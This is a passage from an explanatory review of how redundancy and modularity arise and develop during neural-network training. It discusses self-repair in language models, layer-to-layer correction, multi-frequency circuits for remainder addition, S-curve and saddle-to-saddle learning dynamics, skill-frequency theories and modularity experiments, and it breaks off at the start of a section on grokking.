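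In a small image classifier, doubling the network's width more than doubled the number of spare units. Each doubling multiplied the removable units by 2.70 to 2.93 on average and the repeated units by 2.17 to 2.39. These ranges cover networks trained with dropout, with weight decay, with data augmentation, with all three and with none, so dropout had only a modest effect on how spare units accumulate, at least by these measures. Changing the spread of the starting weights also had an effect, increasing one kind of spare unit while reducing the other.

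The pattern was less uniform in larger classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs. The number of removable units more than tripled with each doubling of width, but the number of repeated units grew by a factor of 1.79 to 2.20, roughly in proportion to width.

Casper and colleagues also trained networks on images with random labels, which a network can memorise but cannot generalise from. The number of spare units still increased as these networks grew wider, so having spare units doesn't show that a network has learned anything general. This weakens the argument that redundancy leads to generalisation, but modules could still help. Dropout could also improve generalisation for reasons unrelated to modules, and the LessWrong post doesn't test the effects of dropout and modules separately.

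### Self-repair in language models

Language models have a more active kind of redundancy. When researchers remove an attention head, other heads sometimes take over part of its work. Wang and colleagues (2022) called this "backup behaviour". *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) named it after the mythical monster that grows new heads, and studied it in a language model with 7 billion parameters (weights and biases).

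They gave the model the beginnings of factual statements, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured how much each layer contributed to the model's preferred next token. Every layer adds its output to a running total, which the model converts into a score for each possible token. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the preferred token's score. Its ablation effect is how much that score falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the ablation effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer's output also removes it from the input to later layers. Outside the late layers, the two measures were poorly correlated.

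McGrath and colleagues then recorded how the later layers responded. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 increased its contribution, while most other attention layers barely changed. Many of the later MLP layers, which consist of ordinary neurons, had been lowering the score of the preferred token, and they now lowered it less. An invented example shows how the two responses combine:

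| Contribution to the score | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Ablated attention layer | +4 | 0 |
| Later attention layer | +1 | +2.5 |
| Later MLP layer | −2 | −1 |
| Total | 3 | 1.5 |

The ablated layer has a direct effect of 4 but an ablation effect of only 1.5. Of the missing 2.5, the later attention layer makes up 1.5 by contributing more, and the MLP layer makes up 1 by subtracting less. Only the attention layer's increase is redundancy. The MLP layer subtracts less because it has less to counteract, and it does not take over any of the ablated layer's function.

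The model was trained without any dropout, so self-repair does not need it. McGrath and colleagues present their individual cases as anecdotal, and the repair was usually partial. They could not tell whether the later attention layer replaced all the information the ablated layer would have supplied or only its effect on the preferred token. The cases also provide little evidence about modularity, because a backup that responds to another layer's failure must depend in some way on what that layer does.

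*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a related kind of dependence in undamaged models. It compared the outputs of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens of text using cosine similarity, which is 1 for outputs that point in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families, the average similarity between neighbouring layers was about −0.2, so each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had just written. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

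The strength of this correction rises roughly in proportion to the previous layer's contribution. If that layer contributes less, there is less to correct, which could make an ablation look milder even without a backup. In one model, OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent after 5% of training, had begun to appear in the middle layers by 21%, and then strengthened and spread.

The two families without the pattern were GPT-2 and Phi. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may be the reason, since both families have it built into their layers. This is tentative, because model families differ in many other ways. If it is right, it supports a weaker version of the LessWrong hypothesis. When a layer depends on its neighbour to correct its output, dropout can disrupt the correction by silencing part of either layer, so training with random failures may make parts less dependent on each other. That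 would help modularity without requiring any part to have a spare.

### Why a network learns two solutions

A second solution can be useful even when nothing fails. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, a 2023 essay with experiments, reports on a network trained on images that combined a handwritten digit with a pattern. The digit and the pattern always had the same label, so either was enough to identify the class. The network learned to use both, at comparable rates.

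The essay explains the benefit with a toy calculation. Suppose one method recognises 90% of images with certainty and guesses among ten classes on the rest. Its accuracy is 91%, and its average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer) is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23. A second method is equally good, and the set of images it has to guess on is independent of the first method's. If the network adds the two methods' scores, it has to guess only on the 1% of images that are difficult for both, and its loss drops to about 0.023. Gradient descent therefore strongly favours learning the second method after the first. When the researchers altered the weights to disable one method and preserve the other, the loss on the combined images rose but remained about ten times lower than the loss of the disabled method.

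Training may also find two small solutions more easily than one large one. Suppose a method works only if ten parameters are right, and a random guess gets each one right half the time. Finding one such method takes about 1,000 guesses, and finding two in succession takes about 2,000. Finding a single method that needs twenty correct parameters all at once takes about a million. Gradient descent doesn't guess at random, but the essay argues that it is similarly more likely to find solutions it can build piece by piece, where each piece lowers the loss on its own.

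On this account, redundancy and modularity have a common cause. A network that learns in small, useful pieces develops parts that can work separately, and some of those parts happen to overlap in what they can do. Finding redundancy and modularity together would therefore not show that pressure for redundancy had produced the modules.

### Remainder addition through several frequencies

In remainder addition, a network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. With 13 as the divisor, 9 and 8 add up to 17, which gives 4. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* describes a network that learned several circuits for this task, each based on a different frequency. The paper calls these circuits redundant but also says they provide complementary information. An idealised version of the calculation shows how both can be true.

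Each circuit arranges the numbers from 0 to 12 around a circle. At frequency 1, consecutive numbers are 1/13 of a turn apart, as on a clock with 13 hours. At frequency 3 they are 3/13 of a turn apart, and at frequency 5, 5/13. The circuit adds two numbers by adding their angles. Adding 13 leads back to the same point on the circle, so the final angle depends only on the sum's remainder after division by 13. A network can add angles using their sines and cosines, because cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

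The circuit then scores each possible answer by how close it lies to the sum on its circle. For frequency *k*, an answer that is wrong by *d* scores cos(2π*kd*/13). The correct answer always scores 1, and the network adds up the scores from all its circuits:

| Answer wrong by | Frequency 1 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.12 | −0.75 | 0.26 |
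| 2 | 0.57 | −0.97 | 0.12 | −0.28 |
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.35 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 4 | −0.35 | 0.89 | −0.97 | −0.44 |
| 5 | −0.75 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 6 | −0.97 | −0.75 | −0.35 | −2.07 |

For 9 + 8, frequency 1 alone narrows the answer to numbers near 4, but it barely separates 4 from 3 and 5, which score 0.89. Frequency 3 easily rules out 3 and 5 but gives 0.89 to 0 and 8, and frequency 5 gives 0.89 to 9 and 12. Every wrong answer that scores well at one frequency scores worse at another, so the correct answer's lead grows from 0.11 with any single frequency to 2.29 with all three.

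The larger lead matters because real circuits are imprecise. Suppose each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. With frequency 1 alone, the answer 5 would outscore the correct answer about a third of the time. Three copies of the frequency 1 circuit, each with its own errors, would reduce that only to about a quarter, because every copy has the same small lead over the same neighbouring answers. With frequencies 1, 3 and 5 together, the strongest wrong answer would outscore the correct answer less than once in 500,000 attempts.

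The circuits are therefore complementary parts rather than copies. They are also redundant, because any one of them would give the correct answer if there were no random errors. Both properties can arise without neurons failing during training, because combining different frequencies makes the correct answer stand out more, which lowers the ordinary loss.

### How redundancy hides modules from ablation

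The remainder-addition circuits would be easy to miss in an ablation experiment that measured only accuracy. In the version without random errors, a researcher could remove any one or two of frequencies 1, 3 and 5, and the network would still answer every question correctly. It would fail only if all three were removed, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that none of them did anything.

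*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* explicitly bases its ablation test on an ideal modular network, in which every subtask is necessary and only one group of neurons performs it. Where that assumption fails, a group can have low importance either because it does nothing or because other neurons can do the same work.

Measuring loss instead of accuracy helps in some cases. Removing frequency 3 reduces the lead of the correct answer from 2.29 to 1.31, removing frequency 5 reduces it to 0.99, and removing frequency 1 to 0.55. The loss would reflect these changes long before accuracy did. But a perfect backup that becomes active only after a failure could restore the loss too. The direct effects used by McGrath and colleagues would then be more informative, because they measure what a part contributes while the network is intact.

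Researchers can also remove several parts together, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly. A model with 1,000 attention heads has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible triples. Finding the largest set of units that can be removed within a given tolerance is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in every case, so Casper and colleagues tested random sets instead. Testing random sets can help estimate how much redundancy a network has overall, but a random set is unlikely to include a particular module and all its backups. Finding those usually requires some idea of which parts do the same job, and the answer can change between checkpoints if a backup forms after the original.

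## What determines when a module forms?

During training, a network's loss often stays nearly flat for a long time and then drops sharply. One explanation is that a module with several components is useless until all of them work. For example, an attention head uses some weights to choose which earlier token to read and others to determine what to copy from it. The head helps only if it reads the right token and copies useful information from it. Gradient descent changes a component in proportion to how much the change would reduce the loss, so each component learns slowly while the others work poorly. As one improves, the others learn faster.

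### The simplest case

Suppose a signal passes through two weights in a row, *w*₁ and *w*₂. Their product *a* is the strength of the connection, and the loss is ½(*s* − *a*)², where *s* is the strength that the task requires. With small steps, gradient descent changes the weights at these rates:

d*w*₁/d*t* = *w*₂(*s* − *a*)/τ

d*w*₂/d*t* = *w*₁(*s* − *a*)/τ

Here *t* counts training steps, and τ is one divided by the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Each weight's rate of change has the other weight as a factor, so if both start at 0.03, each learns at 3% of the speed it would have if the other were already 1.

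Weights that start out equal stay equal, so *a* is the square of either one, and it grows at the rate

d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)/τ

While *a* is small, its growth is proportional to its size, so it grows exponentially from almost nothing. Near the target, the remaining gap shrinks and growth levels off. The result is the same kind of S-shaped curve as in the earlier example of dating a module. To find when it reaches half of the target, collect everything that contains *a* on one side:

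d*a* / (*a*(*s* − *a*)) = 2 d*t*/τ

The left side integrates to (1/*s*) ln(*a*/(*s* − *a*)), which is zero at *a* = *s*/2. From a starting strength of *a*₀, the connection therefore reaches half strength at

*t* = (τ/2*s*) ln(*s*/*a*₀ − 1)

This is a formation time with half strength as its threshold. Other thresholds shift it by a fixed amount:

| Target *s* | Start *a*₀ | 10% of target | 50% | 90% |
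|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.4τ | 3.5τ | 4.6τ |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 4.0τ | 6.2τ | 8.4τ |
| 1 | 0.000001 | 5.8τ | 6.9τ | 8.0τ |

With a learning rate of 0.001, τ is 1,000 steps, so the first connection forms at about step 3,450 and the second at about step 6,210. Halving the target nearly doubles the wait. Starting a connection a thousand times smaller also only doubles it, but the rise from 10% to 90% still takes 2.2τ, so it looks more sudden after the longer wait.

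A single weight with the same target has no such delay. It learns fastest at the start, when the error is largest, and reaches half strength after 0.7τ. The delay also disappears if one of the two weights starts near 1, because the other then gets a strong signal from the start.

### From two weights to a network

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived this curve in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no ReLU or similar function between them. Such a network can compute only what a single layer could, but its weights still multiply one another, so *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) describes it as a tractable model of how depth affects learning.

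The derivation splits the correlations between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, each with its own strength *s*. In data about living things, one pattern might separate animals from plants and a weaker one might separate birds from fish. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights keep the patterns separate, the network learns each pattern along its own S-curve and learns the stronger ones first.

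Random starting weights do not keep the patterns separate, so the patterns compete for hidden units. To test how much this matters, Saxe and colleagues trained networks on 32 items arranged in a five-level hierarchy, with 1,000 features each. The formula approximated learning reasonably well in linear networks with small random weights and in networks whose hidden units used a nonlinear function, tanh. Competition and nonlinearity both made learning happen later than the formula predicted. Saxe and colleagues caution that the good match for nonlinear networks probably depends on the task. With small weights, tanh is almost linear, so the formula may describe early training well and fail later.

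In a real module, each component is a long list of weights rather than one number. A random list of 100 weights typically has an overlap of only about a tenth with the required direction, so the useful part, which lies along that direction, starts small, and the rest is irrelevant. With a squared-error loss, training first lowers the loss quickly by shrinking the irrelevant part, while the useful part grows. The loss then flattens because little of the irrelevant part is left and the useful part is still too small to lower the loss much. A module can therefore be growing exponentially during a plateau, and measuring the useful part would reveal this growth long before the loss did.

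### More components

Adding a third weight to the chain makes the wait much longer. In the first row of the table, a chain of two weights that each start at about 0.032 reaches half strength after 3.5τ. A chain of three weights starting at that size takes about 31τ, because the signal to each weight is proportional to the product of the other two, which is initially only 0.001.

The formation time also becomes more sensitive to the starting weights as a module gains components. Doubling all the starting weights shortens the wait from 3.5τ to 2.8τ when the module has two weights, but from 31τ to 15τ when it has three. Two runs that differ only in their seed might therefore form a simple module at similar times but one with more components at very different times.

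Saxe and colleagues showed that the extra delay in deeper linear networks is inversely related to the initial strength of the whole chain. If that strength starts near the target, even very deep networks need only a limited number of extra steps.

### What copies do to the timing

The same equations can illustrate how redundancy affects timing. This is a calculation for an idealised module, and no experiment stands behind it. Suppose several copies of the two-weight connection feed one output, so their strengths add up to a total *A* that should reach *s*. Copy *i*, with strength *a*ᵢ, grows at the rate

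d*a*ᵢ/d*t* = 2*a*ᵢ(*s* − *A*)/τ

Every copy grows by the same percentage at each step, so the copies keep their initial proportions. Adding up their rates gives the earlier equation with *A* in place of *a*. Ten copies that each start at 0.001 therefore behave like one connection that starts at 0.01. Together they reach half strength after 2.3τ instead of 3.5τ, and a hundred copies would take 1.1τ.

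With redundancy, the combined function forms earlier, but each of the ten copies ends up with only a tenth of the total strength. If a researcher dates the module by ablating one copy and sets the threshold at a loss of half the total strength, the test never detects the module. Measuring all ten copies together gives a formation time of 2.3τ.

With three weights in each copy, the copies no longer keep their proportions. If the weights within a copy are equal, each weight *w* grows at the rate *w*²(*s* − *A*)/τ, so a weight that is twice as large grows four times as fast. Consider two copies, one with weights that start at 0.1 and one with weights that start at 0.08. Their strengths begin at 0.001 and about 0.0005. When training ends at *s* = 1, the shares are:

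| | Stronger copy | Weaker copy |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 66% | 34% |
| Two weights per copy, same starting strengths | 66% | 34% |
| Three weights per copy | 98% | 2% |

The stronger copy reaches the target first, which removes the error that would have trained the weaker one. In this idealised case, modules with more components are less likely to keep equal copies, even if several possible copies exist at the start. The calculation leaves out dropout, which would favour keeping more copies.

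### Saddle-to-saddle dynamics

The S-curve describes one plateau and one rise, but training curves often have several of each. A saddle point is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum, like the top of a mountain pass. In the two-weight example, there is a saddle point where both weights are zero, because each weight's gradient is zero when the other weight is zero. A network that starts near a saddle point takes a long time to move away from it.

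In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021), Jacot, Ged and colleagues conjectured that with very small starting weights, training passes close to a series of saddles, and that at each one the network has learned more independent patterns than at the last. They proved a theorem about the path between the first two saddles and supported the rest with numerical experiments.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) explains why such saddles exist in many kinds of network. If a second unit with all-zero weights is added to the best solution for a network with one hidden unit, the output stays the same and no weight receives a gradient, so the larger network can stall there. Two units with identical weights also receive identical gradients and continue to act as one. A wide network can therefore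 behave like a narrow one for a long time before one or a few more units come into use and the loss drops to the next plateau.

The order in which a network learns patterns depends on its architecture. In a linear network, the data determine the order. Near the start, the weights for a pattern of strength *s* grow as e^(*st*/τ), so small differences in strength become large differences in weight size. If two patterns have strengths 1 and 0.5, and the weights for both start at 0.0001, the weights for the second have reached only 0.01 when those for the first reach 1. All the hidden units learn the stronger pattern together.

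In linear self-attention, a simplified form of the attention in language models, the starting weights determine which head forms next. Each head multiplies three sets of weights, as in the three-weight copies above, and the head with the largest starting weights grows faster than the others.

A sudden drop in the linear network's loss indicates that it has learned a new pattern, but that pattern may be spread over every hidden unit rather than held in a separate group. The same drop in the attention model indicates that one more head has come into use, which is much closer to a new module forming. The loss curve alone doesn't show which of these has happened.

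Zhang and colleagues used the theory to predict the effects of several changes, and simulations confirmed the predictions. Adding units had little effect on the linear network, but adding heads shortened the plateaus in the attention model, because the leading heads then started closer together in size. Making all the patterns equally strong removed every plateau after the first in the linear network but only shortened those plateaus in the attention model. Larger random starting weights shortened the plateaus in both models.

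The theory depends heavily on starting weights that are small or specially structured. Large random weights generally produce smooth learning without stages. Networks with tanh units begin learning much as linear networks do, but Zhang and colleagues expect that they generally don't continue from saddle to saddle. The results about saddles apply to deep networks, but the analysis of how training moves between saddles covers only two-layer networks. For deeper networks, Zhang and colleagues offer a conjecture and some simulations.

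### The race between pathways

A network may be able to solve the same set of tasks with one shared module or with a separate module for each task. In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) propose that these alternatives race, and that whichever learns fastest removes most of the error, leaving little for the others to learn from.

In a gated linear network, switches turn pathways on or off for each input, and everything else is linear. If there are ten kinds of input and ten kinds of output, and the same underlying rule connects each of the 100 combinations, the network could give each combination its own hidden pathway or send them all through a shared one. The shared pathway learns sooner because it gets a training signal from every combination. For weights of the same size, its hidden weights learn 100 times faster than they would in a separate pathway, and its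 input and output weights learn 10 times faster.

The shared pathway doesn't always win, because its advantage is small when training includes only a few outputs for each kind of input. In simulations with ten kinds of input and output, it won reliably once training covered about 40% of the combinations, and the network could then handle the remaining combinations without training on them. Experiments on versions of two image datasets, with rotated inputs and rearranged outputs, showed a similar threshold. These results required small starting weights. Networks with large starting weights learned the trained combinations equally well but failed on the others.

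This is compatible with the result of Csordás and colleagues, even though their networks learned the same adder twice instead of sharing one. Each pair of numbers in their task had only one output, and the race theory predicts only a weak preference for sharing in that case. Saxe and colleagues also specified the gates in advance, so their networks did not have to learn where to send each signal. An ordinary network does, and Csordás and colleagues suspected that having to learn this prevented reuse. Neither study directly tested whether these differences explain the results.

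The theory's main weakness for ordinary networks is that its gates are fixed. It can predict which of several known pathways will form first, but it has no equation for how a network creates them. On one small nonlinear task, a gated network closely matched the loss curve of a ReLU network, but the researchers had chosen its gates to suit that task. Doing the same for a language model would require already knowing most of its circuits.

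### How often a skill is useful

A network also gets more practice at some skills than at others. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that networks learn knowledge and skills in discrete chunks, called quanta, starting with those they use most. The frequencies follow a power law, with the *k*-th most common skill's frequency proportional to 1 divided by a fixed power of *k*. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) instead orders quanta by how useful they are for reducing the loss. The two orders could differ, because a rare skill that prevents large errors could be more useful than a common one that prevents small errors.

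The model was mainly meant to explain why loss falls smoothly as networks and datasets grow, even if each skill appears suddenly. It predicts the order in which skills are learned, but predicting when each one is learned requires a further assumption about how a skill's frequency affects the time needed to learn it.

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, supply one by putting frequency into the S-curve. If a skill appears in a fraction *p* of the training examples, its average gradient shrinks by the same factor, and the formation time becomes

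*t* = (τ/2*ps*) ln(*s*/*a*₀ − 1)

A skill that is one-tenth as common takes ten times as long to form. Common skills therefore form first, but the equation treats each skill separately, so they do not delay the others.

To test this, Nam and colleagues trained a two-layer network on several parity tasks. Each input contained 32 random bits and a label for the task. The network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even, and each task used a different three. Their equation assumes that the network already has a component for each task and only needs to strengthen it. A real network must first learn which bits matter, so they estimated the extra delay from a network trained on one task. That network learned 22 times more slowly than the equation predicted.

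With that single correction, the equation predicted when the network would begin to learn each of five tasks. It was less accurate about when learning would finish, because several neurons contributed to each task and some of them were slow. Formation time would therefore be easier to predict here if it were defined by a low threshold rather than a high one. In a transformer, the attention-based design behind most language models, the time each skill took to reach 5% of its full strength was also inversely proportional to the skill's frequency.

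These tasks suit the equation unusually well because every example belongs to exactly one skill and is labeled with it. In ordinary text, predicting a single token may involve grammar, factual knowledge and arithmetic together, and nobody has a full list of a model's skills or their frequencies. Michaud and colleagues tried to recover such a list from the gradients of language models. The frequencies they found roughly followed a power law, but they call this finding tentative. Nam and colleagues also acknowledge that their equation does not capture complex interactions between skills.

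### The domino effect

Skills may interact simply by competing for the same weights. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The network took only about twice as long to learn the rarer task, and its progress on that task sped up only after it had learned the common one. They call this the domino effect.

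Their explanation involves the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Plain gradient descent takes larger steps for larger gradients. Sign descent uses only the direction of each gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. Suppose a common skill pushes a weight up by 0.9 and a rare one pushes it down by 0.1. Plain gradient descent moves the weight up by an amount proportional to 0.8, so both skills affect the result. Sign descent moves it up by one full step, the same as it would without the rare skill. Once the network has learned the common skill, that skill's push might fall to 0.01. The rare skill then determines the direction, and sign descent takes a full step down. The network therefore learns the rare skill later, but as fast as it learned the common one.

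In a simplified model with two skills, the rarer skill took about twice as long to learn as the more common one under sign descent, however rare it was. Under plain gradient descent, its learning time increased in proportion to its rarity. Adam, an optimizer that scales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients, fell between the two. This difference between optimizers may reconcile the domino effect with the results of Nam and colleagues, who trained their two-layer network with plain gradient descent on random batches.

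The two theories agree about order but give very different dates. For five skills with frequencies proportional to 1/*k*^1.6, as in the parity experiment of Nam and colleagues, the idealised formation times relative to the first skill are:

| Skill | Share of examples | Separate S-curves | Dominoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 3.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 10% | 5.8 | 3 |
| 4 | 6% | 9.2 | 4 |
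| 5 | 5% | 13.1 | 5 |

The domino column assumes that the network learns skills strictly one after another, which would require each skill to be far more common than the next. Liu and colleagues also describe a less extreme version, in which each skill gets a share of the available learning in proportion to its frequency and how much of it remains to be learned. In that version, when one skill makes up 90% of the examples and another 10%, the network has learned 23% of the rare skill by the time it has learned 90% of the common one.

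Real networks seem to fall between the two columns. Liu and colleagues trained networks with Adam on 500 parity tasks. With the best-performing Adam settings, the loss tended to fall with more training steps at a rate between the two predictions. A forecast based on frequency would therefore also have to account for the optimizer and its settings.

### Skills that depend on other skills

Some skills can form only after others because they use the others' results. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a network on three equally common parity tasks. Two used two bits each, and the third used all four of those bits, so the network could solve it by combining the first two answers. The network began to learn the third task just after mastering the first two.

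The third task, parity over four bits, is harder than parity over two, so the network might have learned it last in any case. A control experiment replaced it with parity over four different bits, which the network could not build from its answers to the first two tasks. The network took much longer to learn this version. Learning the first two tasks must therefore have helped with the original third task, which is better evidence of dependence than the order alone.

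Dependence between skills can reverse the order expected from their frequency. In one simulation, the rarest skill had to form first because a second skill relied on it and the most common skill relied on that one. Predicting the order in a real network requires knowing which modules use the output of others, and this usually becomes clear only after the modules have formed.

The equations for these experiments fit the results better than they predict them. For the independent four-bit task, Liu and colleagues had to raise the task's assumed frequency in the equations from 0.0045 to 0.08 after 2,000 steps to match the observed curve, although its real frequency never changed. They suggest that the gradients for parity are small at random starting weights and grow as the network approaches a solution. This would produce the slow start of the S-curve, which is missing from their equations because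 in them a skill's gradient is largest when training begins.

A plateau can therefore mean that a module's components are still forming, that the module is competing with another skill, or that it can't form until another module does. Training the skill alone would help distinguish these explanations. If the delay remained, neither competition with the other skills nor dependence on them could have caused it.

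Some modules may never form. When Liu and colleagues simulated a model with fewer independent directions than skills to learn, improving one skill could make another worse. Some skills remained unlearned, while others improved and then declined. A module in such a network could cross a threshold more than once.

Modularity could itself change when skills are learned. In the strict domino model, 100 skills that share all their weights take 100 times as long to learn as one skill. If each skill has its own hundredth of the weights, it takes ten times as long to learn as it would with all of them, but the network can learn all 100 at once, so the whole set takes a tenth as long as it does with shared weights. Similarly, in a simpler calculation with four goals of very different importance, sign descent learned the goals one after another when every weight affected all four, but at the same pace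 when each goal had its own weight. The researchers gave each goal its own weight by hand, so the calculation shows how existing modules could speed up learning, but not that training would create them.

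## When do modules appear in small networks trained on known tasks?

To find out when training creates modules, researchers have to measure a network repeatedly while it learns. Small networks trained on artificial tasks are convenient for this because researchers know the subtasks, can save checkpoints often, and can train dozens of networks that differ only in their random seed.

### A penalty on shared information

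In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) trained 20 recurrent networks, whose feedback connections let them hold information over time. Each network had 40 neurons to store two independent bits and continuously output both. A brief pulse on one of four inputs switched one of the bits on or off.

The researchers divided the neurons into two groups of 20 in advance and penalised mutual information between the two groups' activity, which a second network estimated during training. The training objective therefore rewarded separation, so the experiment can't show that modules would form without the penalty. Networks trained without it learned the task just as reliably, but their functional modularity was about zero.

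With the penalty, functional modularity (Q for the correlations between neurons) averaged 0.30 at the end of training, and structural modularity (Q for the weights) averaged 0.11. In 10 of the 20 runs, structural modularity stayed below 0.1. The researchers examined one of these runs closely and found that one group of neurons handled both bits, while the other had lost most of its connections and produced mainly noise. Because noise shares little information with the other group's activity, this kept the penalty low without dividing the work.

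In the 10 runs that developed separate structure, functional modularity rose rapidly within the first 300 of 1,000 training steps, and structural modularity rose later and more gradually. Selecting only these runs could have distorted the order, but a second experiment makes that less likely. In that experiment, networks with 100 neurons had to separate a mixture of two chaotic signals, and the average over all 20 runs showed the same order.

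In a control run of the second experiment without an L2 penalty on the weights, functional modularity was as high as before, at 0.38, but structural modularity fell from 0.088 to 0.013. Activity can therefore separate while the weights remain mixed, probably because the information penalty acts on activity, and a weight penalty is needed to shrink connections that are no longer useful. This is consistent with Qian and colleagues' finding that weight decay produced no modules by itself, since the weight penalty here reinforced a division that another pressure had already produced.

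### Sparse penalties on several tasks

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units to perform five calculations on the same two seven-bit numbers: *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*). They did not divide the networks in advance. They compared no penalty with L1 penalties of three strengths, labeled 1, 5 and 10. Each condition had 30 runs and five checkpoints, from epoch (pass through the training data) 1,000 to epoch 5,000.

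At each checkpoint, they estimated how much every weight contributed to every task, and listed the top quarter of weights in each layer for each task. They then scored how far each listed weight's contributions were concentrated on a single task. If *p*ᵣ is the share that goes to task *r*, the score with five tasks is

(Σ *p*ᵣ² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

A weight that matters to only one task scores 1, a weight that matters equally to two scores 0.375, and a weight that matters equally to all five scores 0. A layer's score is the average of its weights' scores, with important weights counting more.

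Without a penalty, specialisation increased only modestly, and the median scores at epoch 5,000 were 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28 in the three layers. If each task's list were a random quarter of the layer's weights, all equally important, the score would be about 0.51, so these networks shared weights between tasks more than expected by chance. Learning several tasks at once did not separate the tasks, perhaps because these calculations have so much in common.

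With the weakest penalty, the medians in the second and third layers reached 0.44 and 0.48. With strength 5, the third layer's median rose from 0.52 at epoch 1,000 to 0.88 at epoch 5,000, and with strength 10 it rose from 0.73 to 0.87. The second layer levelled off at intermediate values under these stronger penalties, and the first layer stayed weakly specialised.

These checkpoints are too far apart to date the change precisely. With a threshold of 0.5, the median third layer specialised before the first checkpoint under both stronger penalties, but never specialised under the weakest one. The scores at epoch 1,000 suggest that a stronger penalty makes specialisation happen earlier.

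The penalties also drive weights towards zero, which shortens the lists. Shorter lists can overlap less by chance, which might account for some of the increase. A test at the end of training gives better evidence. Shi and colleagues removed every weight that was not on one task's list, and the network kept much of its accuracy on that task but lost more on the others. A small transformer showed a similar pattern, although the losses varied between tasks.

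The layers may differ because every task uses the same two inputs, so features computed early can serve all of them, while each task has its own outputs. Shi and colleagues also argue that a sparse penalty can separate tasks more easily once later layers have made the tasks' features less alike. Their proof covers a simplified linear model, so it supports this explanation but doesn't establish it for the networks they trained.

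An L2 penalty produced longer lists and less specialisation than L1. The L1 result need not contradict that of Qian and colleagues, whose L1 networks became sparse but not modular. Shi and colleagues scored the selectivity of individual weights, and selective weights do not have to form groups with few connections between them.

They also tested whether the extracted parts could be reused, feeding the output of the addition weights into the multiplication weights to calculate *a*(*a* + *b*) without any retraining. With the two stronger penalties, the combined parts matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on that task. Recombination also worked without a penalty, so the penalty was not necessary for reuse, but it made the parts much smaller. The researchers supplied the routing themselves, a step that Csordás and colleagues suspected ordinary networks fail to learn.

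### Modularity and accuracy in the same run

A module could appear before a network performs well, at the same time or afterwards. In *Emergence and reconfiguration of modular structure for synaptic neural networks*, Gu, Mattar and colleagues (2023) measured modularity and accuracy in 120 networks with 120 hidden units each. The networks had to recognise whether an input matched the one from five steps earlier. Some of their connections changed while they ran, which gave them a short-term memory.

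The researchers trained each network for 1,000 epochs and tested it every 10. They calculated functional modularity from the correlations between hidden units. Faint groups were visible by epoch 10, became clearer by epoch 200 and kept sharpening after that. The number of groups fell as modularity rose.

Within a single run, modularity and accuracy rose together, and their correlation approached 1 midway through training before falling to about 0.6. Across the 120 networks at the same epoch, the correlation was positive early in training but became negative later, when more modular networks tended to be less accurate. The correlation within runs is weak evidence that modules help, because any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated. Comparing networks at the same epoch removes this shared trend. Gu and colleagues suggest that very strong modularity may limit what a network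 can represent.

In some runs, accuracy barely changed during the first 200 epochs, but units switched groups increasingly often as the network processed its inputs. The organisation of activity was therefore changing before accuracy improved, although switching groups is not the same as forming a module.

In an older study of image classifiers, modularity and performance seemed to rise together. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Dynamics of DNNs Using Graph Modularity*, saved two standard networks, ResNet18 and VGG16, after each of the first 30 epochs. Modularity rose almost in proportion to accuracy in the deep layers but barely changed in the shallow ones.

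However, the nodes in their graph were images, not neurons. They linked each image to the three others that produced the most similar activity in a layer, then used Q to measure whether linked images belonged to the same class. A high Q means the layer separates the classes, which the last layers of an accurate classifier have to do anyway. The result shows how class separation develops, but not when groups of neurons take on different functions.

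### Grokking

Grokking is a delayed jump from memorising the training data to generalising. A network learning remainder addition, for example, may answer every training question correctly while failing on new ones, then start answering those correctly thousands of epochs later. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens in between. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of all pairs of numbers, with 113 as the divisor, and divided its training into three phases:

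| Phase | Approximate epochs | Change in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | It learns the training answers individually |
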